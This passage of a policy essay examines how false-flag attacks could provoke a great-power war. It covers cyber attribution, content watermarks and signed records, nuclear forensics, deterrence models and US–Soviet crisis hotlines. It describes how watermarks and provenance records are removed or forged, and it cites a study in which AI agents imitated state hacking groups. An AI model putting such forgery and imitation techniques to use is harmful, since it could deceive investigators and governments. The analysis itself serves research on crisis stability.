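Monitoring the wrong state could still help. If American spies had access to the Chinese unit that seemed responsible for an attack and found no trace of the operation, they would have some reason to doubt China's guilt. This would be fairly weak evidence, since a different Chinese unit might have done it.

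Publishing such intelligence can reveal how a government obtained it. Hackers react quickly to exposure. When Kaspersky published a report in 2014 on a spying operation called Careto, its operators shut it down within an hour. A government that learned someone was reading its messages would probably also act fast.

Officials therefore often accuse a state without showing their evidence, or only hint that it was responsible. In a 2012 speech, US defence secretary Leon Panetta described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press widely took this as an accusation, although Panetta never said that Iran was responsible.

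Public sources are sometimes enough for attribution. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker known as "cpyy" to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai, partly through pictures in an online photo album. This worked because the hacker was careless, and a provoker might be more careful.

### Signed records and watermarks

When a video is suspicious, investigators first have to find out whether the event it shows happened. Two technologies can help, but neither was designed to catch a hostile state.

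Under the C2PA standard (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a file carries a record of how it was made and edited. The camera or program that creates the record signs it cryptographically, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the record. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a valid record does not prove the content true. It shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since, so its value depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

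A watermark is a faint pattern in a picture or recording that people don't notice but software can detect. If an image contains the watermark of a company's AI tool, that tool probably made or altered it. The watermark does not normally show who used the tool, although the company's records might.

Signatures would be most useful for official statements. If a defence ministry signed every video it released, an unsigned announcement of war would immediately look suspicious. But nobody would expect a signature on a supposedly leaked recording of generals planning an attack. An accused state could also sign a video of its missile launchers parked in their garages, but a distrustful rival could not tell from the signature when the video was filmed or whether it was staged.

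Neither method identifies the author of an unmarked fake. A provoker could use a model that adds no watermark, or remove the marks afterwards. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary handling, such as taking a screenshot, can also remove a signed record. If OpenAI's checking tool finds no marks, the result is inconclusive.

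Watermarks are now very common. Google says it has put them on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Signed records are still rare. *C2PA content credentials* (2026), a survey by the news media standards body IPTC, found them on only 15 of 6,845 images.

Social media companies often fail to use the marks that do exist. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Laws in California and the European Union began requiring AI companies to offer public detection tools on August 2, 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no such tool at seven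 of the 13 companies it examined. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own AI had made.

Good watermarks survive ordinary editing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security research, puts the robustness of Google's image watermark above 99% for common edits, but says no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows exactly how the system works. Young and colleagues expect state attackers to be able to defeat watermarks, signed records and fingerprinting, which compares a file with a database of known ones. Fingerprinting could still catch recycled material, such as the video-game clip of the burning aircraft carrier.

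An attacker can also add a false mark. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack exploited a flaw in a Nikon camera that year to get an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane signed and validated. Nikon cancelled all the certificates it had issued. A provoker might do the opposite and add an AI watermark to genuine footage so that people dismiss it.

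### Nuclear debris

After a nuclear explosion, scientists can analyse the debris to learn what the weapon contained, something about its design, how old the material was and where it may have come from. David Chichester of Idaho National Laboratory notes that this involves comparing the results with databases of earlier samples or computer simulations. Investigators would therefore have more trouble with a weapon unlike any they had on record.

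Attribution is slow compared with the pace of a nuclear crisis. An American aircraft collected debris from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 a few days after the explosion, and President Harry Truman announced the test several weeks later, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*. In 2010 the US National Academies warned that debris from an unknown device is hard to interpret both accurately and quickly, and that officials would face enormous pressure to release partial results. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) found that the American timeline had improved despite organisational setbacks.

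Even quick attribution would come after the first explosion, though perhaps in time to prevent further retaliation. It might also identify the country that made the material rather than whoever had stolen or bought it. A provoker that relied on hacking and false warnings would leave no debris to analyse.

### How long attribution has taken

Governments rarely reveal when they became confident about a culprit, so the third column below gives the first substantial finding known to outsiders. Some governments may have known sooner. Times run from the attack unless a date is given. *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND Corporation study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), is the source for the dates of the two banking cases and of CrowdStrike's finding on the Democratic Party.

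| Case | First suspicion | First known finding | Public accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military networks, 1998 | Iraq, within weeks | Most of a month: teenagers | No state to accuse |
| US banks, 2012 | Iran, through official leaks | Date not public | 3–4 years: US indictment |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State, at once | 2 months: Russia | 10 years: France |
| Bangladesh's central bank, 2016 | Various states and criminals | 3 months: North Korean hackers | 13 months: unnamed US officials |
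| Democratic Party, 2016 | Russia | June 2016: Russia | October 2016: United States |
| Fake nuclear threat to Pakistan, 2016 | Israel, at once | Nearly 2 years: Iranian network | None known |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | North Korea, at once | Under 3 weeks: Russia | More than 2½ years: Britain |

The date of a public accusation is a poor guide to how long the investigation took, as the gap of almost ten years between attack and accusation in the TV5Monde case shows. An early accusation may also come with little proof. In the Democratic Party case, the US government published a technical report on December 29, 2016, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the report contained little forensic evidence for the October accusation.

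The investigations still took weeks or months. A conventional crisis can change within hours, and a missile warning may leave only minutes to respond. Great powers would investigate much faster if they feared war, because governments put more people and money into serious cases. But Rid and Buchanan point out that investigators with less time do worse work, and that political events may move faster than they can.

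AI can speed up part of attribution, as it did when Anthropic investigated the Chinese hacking campaign. Suppose technical work takes ten days and getting a report from a spy takes another three weeks. If AI shortens only the technical work, to one day, the total falls from 31 days to 22. AI can also translate and search messages, but only after someone has intercepted them.

AI companies may also have a new kind of evidence. A hacker's requests to an AI model might show why the hacker wanted a piece of malicious code, which is seldom clear from the code itself. The companies would not see these requests if a provoker ran a model on its own machines.

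Rid and Buchanan argued in 2014 that nobody could fully automate attribution. AI models can now do far more of the technical work, but it still seems impossible to fully automate identifying which government gave the order.

### Clearing the wrongly accused

In a crisis, a government mainly needs to know whether its rival carried out the attack. It can search for the real culprit later.

Showing that a threat is false can take much less time than finding out who was behind it. Israel exposed the fake nuclear threat to Pakistan nearly two years before anyone traced it to an Iranian network. In the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, learning that the rocket was not heading for Russia would have been reassuring even if nobody had known who launched it.

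Finding the culprit means answering all three of the questions about machines, people and governments. A single contradiction may be enough to cast doubt on the case against an innocent state. Suppose a government is 80% sure that its rival attacked it, and then finds a mistake in the evidence that is ten times as likely if someone framed the rival. The chance that the rival is guilty becomes:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) ≈ 29%

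The other 71% covers every other suspect, so the government may have no idea which of them did it. But the drop in the rival's chance of being guilty could be enough to prevent retaliation. In the "blame game" example, blaming a suspect made sense if the chance that it was both guilty and vulnerable exceeded 60%, or only 27% under heavy political pressure. If the rival has an 80% chance of being vulnerable, the new evidence lowers the combined chance from 64% to 23%, which is too low to justify blame even under heavy pressure.

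The accused state can help clear itself. Lin points out that an institution that monitors traffic in and out of its networks may be able to show that an attack did not come from there. Two great powers would find this harder, because neither would want the other's investigators looking through its military networks, and either might suspect that copies of the traffic records were forged. If the provoker had really worked through the accused state's servers, as Turla did with those of Pakistani hackers, the records would confirm that the attack came from those servers, but they might also show an outsider breaking in.

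Clearing a suspect isn't always quicker than finding the culprit. In 1998 American investigators cleared Iraq by finding the teenagers responsible. A guilty state could also leave clumsy evidence against itself and then claim that someone had framed it. A mistake in the evidence should therefore prompt a government to delay retaliation and keep investigating, but the government shouldn't treat it as proof that the suspect is innocent.

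### Who has to be convinced

A president can ask intelligence officers how they know something and see material that the public can't. Allies usually see less, but some share intelligence and can check parts of the case themselves. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, six governments blamed Russia within a week of one another, which suggests they had coordinated.

The rival is the hardest to convince. If Washington told Beijing that a third state had attacked China and framed the United States, Beijing might assume Washington was lying to protect itself. Beijing would need evidence it could check, such as an internet address or a piece of code to look for on its own computers.

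Such evidence does not always persuade. In 2013 the security company Mandiant accused a Chinese military unit of stealing data from at least 141 victims and published more than 3,000 technical clues. China, which had good reason to deny the accusation, dismissed it as groundless. After a catalytic attack, however, both target powers would want the real culprit found, and each might hold clues that the other lacked.

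Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require governments to support public accusations with enough evidence for others to cross-check them. At the time, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking the development of such standards. This protects their sources, but it also means other governments often have to take an accusation on trust.

### An independent investigator

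RAND's 2017 study, which Microsoft funded, proposed an international body that would investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. The body would have 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Teams, often of fewer than ten investigators, would work on individual cases at the victim's request and state how confident they were in each finding.

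Governments could volunteer information to the attribution body but could not be members, because Davis and colleagues feared that states would withhold evidence, make accusations for political reasons and steer the body away from their own operations. Microsoft first proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but later also favoured a non-governmental one, according to the Internet Governance Project.

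The body would lack some of the best evidence, because governments hold it and will not share it. Davis and colleagues accept this and say that the body could then announce that it needed government intelligence to reach a conclusion. An attack by a skilled provoker is one of the cases most likely to require that intelligence. A great power would also be very unlikely to let outside experts into its missile-warning network, and even a willing victim might wait weeks for an answer.

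International investigations have worked better when there was physical evidence. International teams published technical evidence implicating North Korea in the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan and Russia in the 2014 downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. Both countries denied responsibility, but Davis and colleagues say the findings were widely accepted. Governments took part in both investigations, so these examples are better evidence for international cooperation than for leaving governments out.

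An independent body would probably be most useful for attacks on civilian targets and for public fakes, where outsiders can examine much of the evidence. It could also warn fairly early that the public evidence was too weak to blame anyone. Governments could ignore the warning if they believed they had better secret evidence, but they would at least have to explain to their allies why they were so sure.

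## Whether better attribution would deter a provoker

Good attribution can stop a government from retaliating against the wrong country after an attack. It might also prevent the attack, because a state that expects investigators to identify it has less reason to attack. But economists who modelled the problem found that some improvements in attribution lead to more attacks. Their model leaves out the provoker's motive, and including it changes the result again.

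### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a "signal", which stands for everything the defender knows about the incident, such as the servers involved, the style of the code and the choice of target.

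The signal is noisy, so the defender can make three kinds of error. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack that did not happen. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt on its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts for the damage the Stuxnet worm was doing to its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong party for an attack.

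After seeing a signal, the defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty:

chance that i is guilty = γpᵢπᵢ / [nπ₀ + γ Σⱼ pⱼ(πⱼ − π₀)]

- n is the number of possible attackers.
- γ is the chance that one of them, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack.
- pᵢ is the chance that attacker i uses its opportunity.
- πᵢ is the chance that this signal appears if i attacked, and π₀ is the chance that it appears if nobody did.
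- Σⱼ means adding up the terms for all the attackers.

The formula compares how often i's attacks produce this signal with how often the signal appears for any reason. The defender retaliates against i if its benefit from hitting a guilty i is greater than the chance that i is innocent, where the loss from hitting an innocent state is set at 1. A defender with a benefit of 0.5 therefore needs to be more than 50% sure that i is guilty.

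Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, and one of them always has an opportunity to attack (n = 2, γ = 1). A signal that "looks like A" appears with probability 0.8 if A attacked, 0.4 if B did and 0.01 if nobody did. If each uses 10% of its opportunities, then when this signal appears, the chance that A attacked is 0.08/0.138, or 58%, and the chance that B did is 0.04/0.138, or 29%. The other 13% is the chance that nobody attacked and the signal is a false alarm.

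If A becomes twice as aggressive, its chance of guilt rises to 74% and B's falls to 18%, although B has done nothing differently. Since B then faces less risk of retaliation, it attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues show that whenever one attacker in their model becomes more aggressive, none of the others becomes less so and some may attack more. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Alexander Wolitzky drew the practical lesson that a country whose first instinct is always to hit back at Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity.

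### Which improvements help and which backfire

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because each remaining alarm is more believable. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the additional attacks it detects, or if its ability to tell attackers apart stays the same.

A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting one it cannot attribute. In 1998, American officials could not at first tell whether attacks by teenage hackers came from Iraq. If that confusion made them less willing to retaliate against an actual Iraqi attack, they would have deterred Iraq better by never detecting the teenagers.

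Better detection backfires when the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In one invented example, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran misses a third of the Israeli attacks, but it can be certain that any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Then Iran improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough about apparent Saudi attacks to retaliate for them. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more, which makes Iran less sure about apparent Israeli attacks too. In the end, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

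Trying to be more certain about who attacked can also backfire. In another example, when the United States sees an attack from North Korean servers, it retaliates two-thirds of the time. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds the code in only a quarter of attacks. When the code is missing, the Americans wonder whether there was an attack at all and retaliate only a third of the time. The overall chance that an attack leads to retaliation falls from 50% to about 42%, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%.

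The same hesitation could help a defender worried about provokers. If someone had forged the attack to look North Korean, the missing code would be a reason not to retaliate against North Korea. So an improvement in attribution that weakens ordinary deterrence can still make a false flag less likely to work, at least until the forger learns to copy the code.

These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. Governments often keep their best methods secret, and a secret improvement cannot deter a provoker that doesn't know about it, though it can still help the government identify who was responsible. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even when its attribution is poor and the attacker cannot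 verify the signal.

### Whom attackers imitate

When Baliga and colleagues let one attacker in their model imitate the others, it prefers to imitate states that are aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy. Imitating a state whose attacks are easy to identify helps the attacker because the defender is especially inclined to believe evidence that points to such a state.

This fits Russia's choice of North Korea as a scapegoat at the 2018 Olympics. A catalytic provoker has less choice about whom to blame, because it has to frame the other target power even if that power is hard to imitate.

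China would be a fairly convenient state to frame in a US–China crisis, since many Americans already suspect it of cyberattacks. But that reputation also makes Washington cautious. Investigators traced GhostNet, a worldwide spying operation exposed in 2009, to China, but wrote that another state might have worked from inside the country to mislead observers. Baliga and colleagues think concern about false flags is a key reason the United States has been so reluctant to retaliate for attacks that seem Chinese.

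AI may make more states' hackers easy to imitate. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five state hacking groups on simulated networks. In the ten break-ins that succeeded, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, but they did not test this on investigators, who would also have intelligence from other sources.

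### An attacker that wants someone else punished

In the model, an attacker gains nothing when the defender punishes another state. A state that steals military secrets may welcome another state being blamed, but only because it escapes punishment itself. A catalytic provoker acts in order to get the other state punished.

The published model leaves out this motive, though Sandeep Baliga was aware of it. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), he said that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it".

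The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds it. In the original, attacker i attacks if the act itself brings it more than a certain cutoff, which is the extra risk of retaliation that attacking creates. The cost of suffering retaliation is set at 1. Now suppose that i also gains b whenever the defender strikes another state, j. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the chances that the defender retaliates against i and j after a given signal, the cutoff becomes:

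cutoff for i = sum over all signals of (πᵢ − π₀)(rᵢ − b × rⱼ)

Take the signal that looks like A, and let B be the provoker. The signal appears with probability 0.4 if B attacked and 0.01 if nobody did. Suppose the defender responds to it by hitting B 20% of the time and A 60% of the time, and that a strike on A is worth half as much to B as retaliation would cost it (b = 0.5). The cutoff for this one signal is:

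(0.4 − 0.01) × (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ −0.04

Without the extra gain, B would attack only if the act itself brought it more than about 0.08. With the gain, the cutoff is negative, so B would attack even if the act itself brought it nothing or a small loss.

Other signals could still deter B. Suppose a second signal looks like B in half of B's attacks and in 1% of cases where nobody attacked, and that the defender then hits B 60% of the time and A only 5%. This adds about 0.28 to the cutoff, bringing the total to 0.24, so B would need a substantial gain from the act itself. But if B gets better at forgery, so that 80% of its attacks look like A's and only 10% look like its own, the total falls to about −0.03, and B is again willing to attack without any such gain. Better attribution would therefore deter B if it made B's attacks look like B's more often, but better forgery could cancel that effect.

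The extension treats the defender's responses as fixed, but a real defender would learn. If it came to expect B to provoke at every opportunity and A to attack only 10% of the time, it would see an 82% chance that B was behind a signal that looks like A. A provoker therefore does best when nobody has considered it a suspect. After the first exposed attempt, governments would probably look much harder for a third party.

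Including this motive can also change the effect of stronger retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, whereas adding a milder one can weaken it. But a provoker may want the defender to use its most destructive weapon on the other target power. Heavier retaliation makes being caught worse for the provoker, but it may also increase what the provoker gains if the deception works.

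### Restraint and what it costs

A defender can keep the provoker from benefiting by not retaliating until the evidence is clear. In the example, if the defender retaliates against nobody after the signal that looks like A, B's cutoff for that signal rises from −0.04 to zero, and B gains nothing from framing A. Retaliating half as often against both A and B would leave the cutoff negative, at about −0.02. Restraint works best when it protects the state that the evidence seems to incriminate, which is also the state the public is likely to want to punish.

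The drawback is that A may be a real attacker. Before, A's cutoff under this signal was 0.79 × 0.6, or about 0.47, so A would attack only for a fairly large gain. With no retaliation, A's cutoff falls to zero as well. Unless other signals deter it, A will attack for almost any gain, and it may even leave false clues to make its own attacks look ambiguous.

There is a serious case against restraint. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence is mainly a question of political resolve, and that only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. An opponent that sees a government leave repeated attacks unanswered may conclude that the next one will go unanswered too. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal that would go further by holding governments responsible for any attack launched from their territory, whoever carried it out. This would encourage governments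 to police their networks, but a provoker would only need to route an attack through a server in another country to have that country held responsible.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommend a policy between these positions. A government should commit in advance to retaliating harder than it otherwise would after clear attacks and less after ambiguous ones. In one of their examples, a defender that makes no commitment retaliates half the time after both a moderate and a strong signal. With a commitment, it retaliates 75% of the time after the strong signal and never after the moderate one, and suffers fewer attacks.

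The essay opens with an invented example of the kind of crisis to avoid. Iranian hackers steal American fighter-jet plans through a Chinese server, using North Korean techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. China takes the accusation for a pretext and causes blackouts around Washington that kill several people. An American missile strike then kills two dozen Chinese programmers. In this story, Iran wants the plans and may not want a war at all, so even an ordinary thief can set off catalytic escalation if the victim responds too quickly.

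The case for patience is stronger in practice than in the model, where the defender must decide after seeing one signal. A real government can wait for more evidence unless it fears an imminent first strike.

Misattribution might occasionally limit the damage. Baliga and colleagues suggest that an innocent state hit by mistake may not hit back if it cannot tell who attacked it. This "firewall" depends on the victim retaliating covertly, since a missile strike would leave little doubt about who launched it. The firewall would also weaken as the innocent state's own attribution improved.

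Sharing the decision among allies is another form of restraint. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models an imaginary alliance of four states that jointly own their means of retaliation. Letting one country decide works worst, and a majority vote usually gives the best balance between punishing real attackers and avoiding mistakes. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance of doing so by mistake. One country acting alone would retaliate correctly 80% of the time and mistakenly 10% of the time. If at least three of the four must agree, those chances become 82% and about 0.4%. But the calculation assumes the members judge independently, and a provoker might fool all of them with the same forged evidence.

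### Why the target powers may not ignore a known provoker

Exposing a provoker may not end the crisis. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, by Baliga and Sjöström, models a third party that gains from conflict and whose identity and aims are known to everyone. Two leaders each choose between a peaceful and an aggressive action without knowing how much the other dislikes conflict. The third party has inside knowledge of one leader and sends a public message before they choose.

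The message works through fear. A leader gains from aggression on balance if:

μ − c + (d − μ) × p > 0

Here c is the leader's loss from acting aggressively, μ is the gain from doing so when the other side is peaceful, d is the loss from staying peaceful when the other side is aggressive, and p is the chance that the other side will be aggressive. If c = 4, μ = 2 and d = 6, aggression makes sense only when p is above 50%. A leader who puts the chance at 40% stays peaceful, but a provocation that raises it to 60% makes aggression the better choice. If the rival reasons the same way, each leader's fear of attack gives the other good reason to fear one too.

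Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, but they cannot just agree to ignore the message, because neither trusts the other to keep the agreement, and a leader who does not react may look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström also suggest that provocation is more likely to benefit the provocateur when tension is already high.

The provocateur in this model does not frame anyone, so the model fits an open provocation better than a false flag. It still suggests that the target powers need some reason to trust each other's restraint, as well as correct identification of the culprit. Revealing that a third state faked a Chinese attack would remove Washington's original grievance, but it would not automatically persuade either side to take its forces off alert.

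### Whether the threat of exposure is enough

The most optimistic evidence that a provoker would be exposed comes from research on terrorism. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a 2013 International Security policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, reports that investigators traced 73% of high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of moderate- and high-fatality attacks on the soil of the United States or a major ally. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the share traced was only 40% for attacks that killed four people or fewer. Lieber and Press conclude that a state could not expect to stay anonymous after giving terrorists a nuclear weapon, and that American officials weaken deterrence when they complain in public about poor attribution.

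A provoker faces a similar problem, since an attack serious enough to start a war would probably also prompt the most thorough investigation. But terrorist groups often want people to know what they did, and these figures do not measure how quickly investigators succeeded or how often they detected a state's false flag. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) was more doubtful even about the nuclear case, judging it uncertain whether attribution could deter anonymous attacks.

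The timing of attribution matters more to a provoker than to a state that sponsors terrorism. If investigators identify the provoker before the victim retaliates, it fails to start the conflict it wanted and may also be punished. The prospect of being identified a year later can deter it only through the threat of punishment.

### Punishing a desperate state

That threat may mean little to a state that is already close to ruin. In the extension, b is the value of the provoker's prize divided by the harm it would suffer from punishment. If the prize is worth 5 and the harm is 10, b is 0.5. If the state has so little left to lose that the same punishment would do only 2 in harm, b rises to 2.5. With a 60% chance that the defender strikes the framed state, even certain retaliation against the provoker would then not produce a positive cutoff for that signal. The defender would do better to reduce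 the chance of striking the wrong state, because that makes the provoker less likely to get its prize, however little it fears punishment.

Punishment could still work if it threatened something the state had not yet lost. For Iran or North Korea, that might be trade with China, so a warning from Beijing would probably deter them more than another one from Washington. Leaders may also care more about their own survival than about further damage to the economy.

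The state must also believe that it can avoid the punishment by behaving well. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion by Reid Pauly, argues that even severe and credible threats fail without this assurance. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein decided that sanctions on Iraq would continue whether or not he admitted weapons inspectors, so he saw little reason to comply. A state under blockade might see little reason to avoid a provocation if it expected the blockade to continue regardless.

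An offer of sanctions relief would give a desperate state something to lose. In the earlier calculation, the state expected to gain 2 from provoking a war and to lose only 1 through punishment. If exposure, which had a 50% chance, also meant losing relief worth 4, the expected loss would rise to 3 and exceed the expected gain. Governments may find it hard to offer relief to a hostile state, and the state may not believe them. Relief also would not deter a leader who expected to be overthrown anyway.

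Destroying any regime that tried to start a great-power war would be the strongest punishment available, but if great powers threatened this, another state could plant evidence of such a plot and have a regime destroyed for something it had not done.

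## Where a US–China or NATO–Russia crisis could be stopped

Threats of punishment can deter a provoker only before it acts. Once a deception is under way, the two target powers have to stop the crisis themselves, which they can rarely do without talking to each other. Washington and Moscow opened a direct line in 1963, and in the early 1970s they signed two agreements that cover some of what a provoker might do. China is not a party to either agreement.

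### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers once had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the direct line between Washington and Moscow to this experience. The United States proposed the line that December, and it opened on August 30, 1963. It began as a teletype link, and the two governments later added satellites, fax and, in 2008, email.

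The hotline's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), published by the Federation of American Scientists, committed each government to "prompt delivery to its head of government" of anything the other leader sent. In a document published by the National Security Archive (c. 1977), the American procedure required a senior officer at the Pentagon's command centre to call the White House and confirm that an outgoing message was authentic and that the president had approved it. This could take as little as five minutes. Operators were still testing the line every hour fifty years after it opened, according to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*.

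Leaders need much longer to decide what to say over a hotline than to send the message. On June 10, 1967, the most dangerous morning of that month's Arab–Israeli war, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged six hotline messages in about three hours. The gaps ranged from 14 to 66 minutes, according to times listed by The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship. A government that detects incoming missiles may have only 15 to 30 minutes to act, so at that pace it might get one answer or none.

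The line did help two days earlier, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. American aircraft headed for the ship, and Moscow might have thought they were about to join the war against Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that they were going only to investigate. A third country had attacked one superpower close to a client of the other, and Johnson's prompt explanation removed one way the conflict could have spread.

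Leaders have also ignored the hotline or used it to apply pressure. Miller notes that nobody used it in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. During the India–Pakistan war of 1971, Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, helped draft a hotline message meant "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter said that he used the hotline to send his toughest message to the Soviets, about their invasion of Afghanistan. The hotline's speed also caused trouble in 1967, when leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages had overtaken the slower reports.

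Washington and Moscow later set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which mainly exchange the notices that arms treaties require. The centres can also send unscheduled messages, and their staff test the line every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). Officials can use such a channel to discuss a puzzling incident without involving a president. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centres have proved their worth, but admit that how much they have reduced the risk of war is hard to measure.

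### The Soviet proposal of 1970 and the two agreements

In April 1970 the chief Soviet arms negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, proposed joint measures to reduce the chance of war "through provocative attack by a third party", almost exactly the danger that Herman Kahn had described ten years earlier. The request appears in an editorial note to the *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1970). Semenov's only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, which might have helped each side recognise that a missile from an unexpected stretch of ocean was someone else's.

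By July the Soviets had gone further, in a note that Semenov handed to the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, at a concert in Vienna. Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the note seemed almost to suggest "a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger expected no great difficulty over technical arrangements for the two countries to notify each other, but thought the political side would significantly change international relations. Dobrynin replied that he had doubted the wording himself and that Moscow would drop the clause if Washington objected.

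Neither man named a country in that exchange, but China was the obvious candidate. It had nuclear weapons and had fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969. Washington was beginning to seek better relations with Beijing, so it had little reason to join what might look like a pact against China.

The agreement that the two governments signed on September 30, 1971 contains no promise of joint action against a provoker. It does contain several duties that would matter in a catalytic crisis, as the text in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) shows:

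- Under Article 2, each side must immediately report an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war.
- Under Article 3, each must report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities", if these could create a risk of nuclear war.
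- Under Article 5, each must try to keep the other from misinterpreting its actions in other unexplained nuclear incidents, and may ask for information.
- Under Article 6, urgent messages should go mainly over the hotline.

Article 3 of the 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement is still useful. If American officials found malicious code in a missile-warning network and feared that it could lead to war, they would have a duty to tell Moscow, even if Moscow was their main suspect. They might well hesitate, because the message would reveal a weakness and, if the intruder was Russian, alert it to the discovery. The agreement also has large gaps. It does not cover forged videos or attacks on power grids, and Article 5 lets a government request information but does not oblige the other to supply it.

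The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) is broader. If a dispute seems to risk nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, they "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations with each other", even when the danger comes from relations between other countries. This makes it the closest thing to a treaty on catalytic war. Kissinger, who negotiated it, later called it only "marginally useful".

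### The first test, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel about four months after the 1973 agreement. After a ceasefire broke down and Israeli forces encircled an Egyptian army, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest, according to documents held by the National Security Archive. On the night of October 24 he proposed that Soviet and American troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon refused, he wrote in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), the Soviet Union might have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

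Kissinger took the Soviet message as a serious threat. Twenty minutes after it arrived, he told Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, that the Soviets would not have tried it with "a functioning President", since Nixon was weakened by the Watergate scandal. The United States raised the alert level of its forces, including nuclear forces. NATO allies later complained about receiving no advance notice.

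The alert baffled the leadership in Moscow. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, a Soviet official who attended the Politburo meeting the next day reports that Brezhnev asked what the alert had to do with his letter. In a draft held in a University of Maryland archive, Soviet officials suggested asking Nixon to explain the American measures under Article IV of the new agreement, but they thought of the treaty only after Washington had acted. In *Brezhnev and Nixon*, Radchenko (2018) concludes that the scare was "simply a case of bad crisis management".

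Washington had a genuine message from a known author, a working hotline and a new duty to consult, yet it went on alert instead of asking for clarification. A deceived government would have to respond more carefully than Washington did, with less reliable information.

### What connects Washington and Beijing

In 1998, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, nearly three decades after a Nixon White House official first recommended one. They added a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 and a hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

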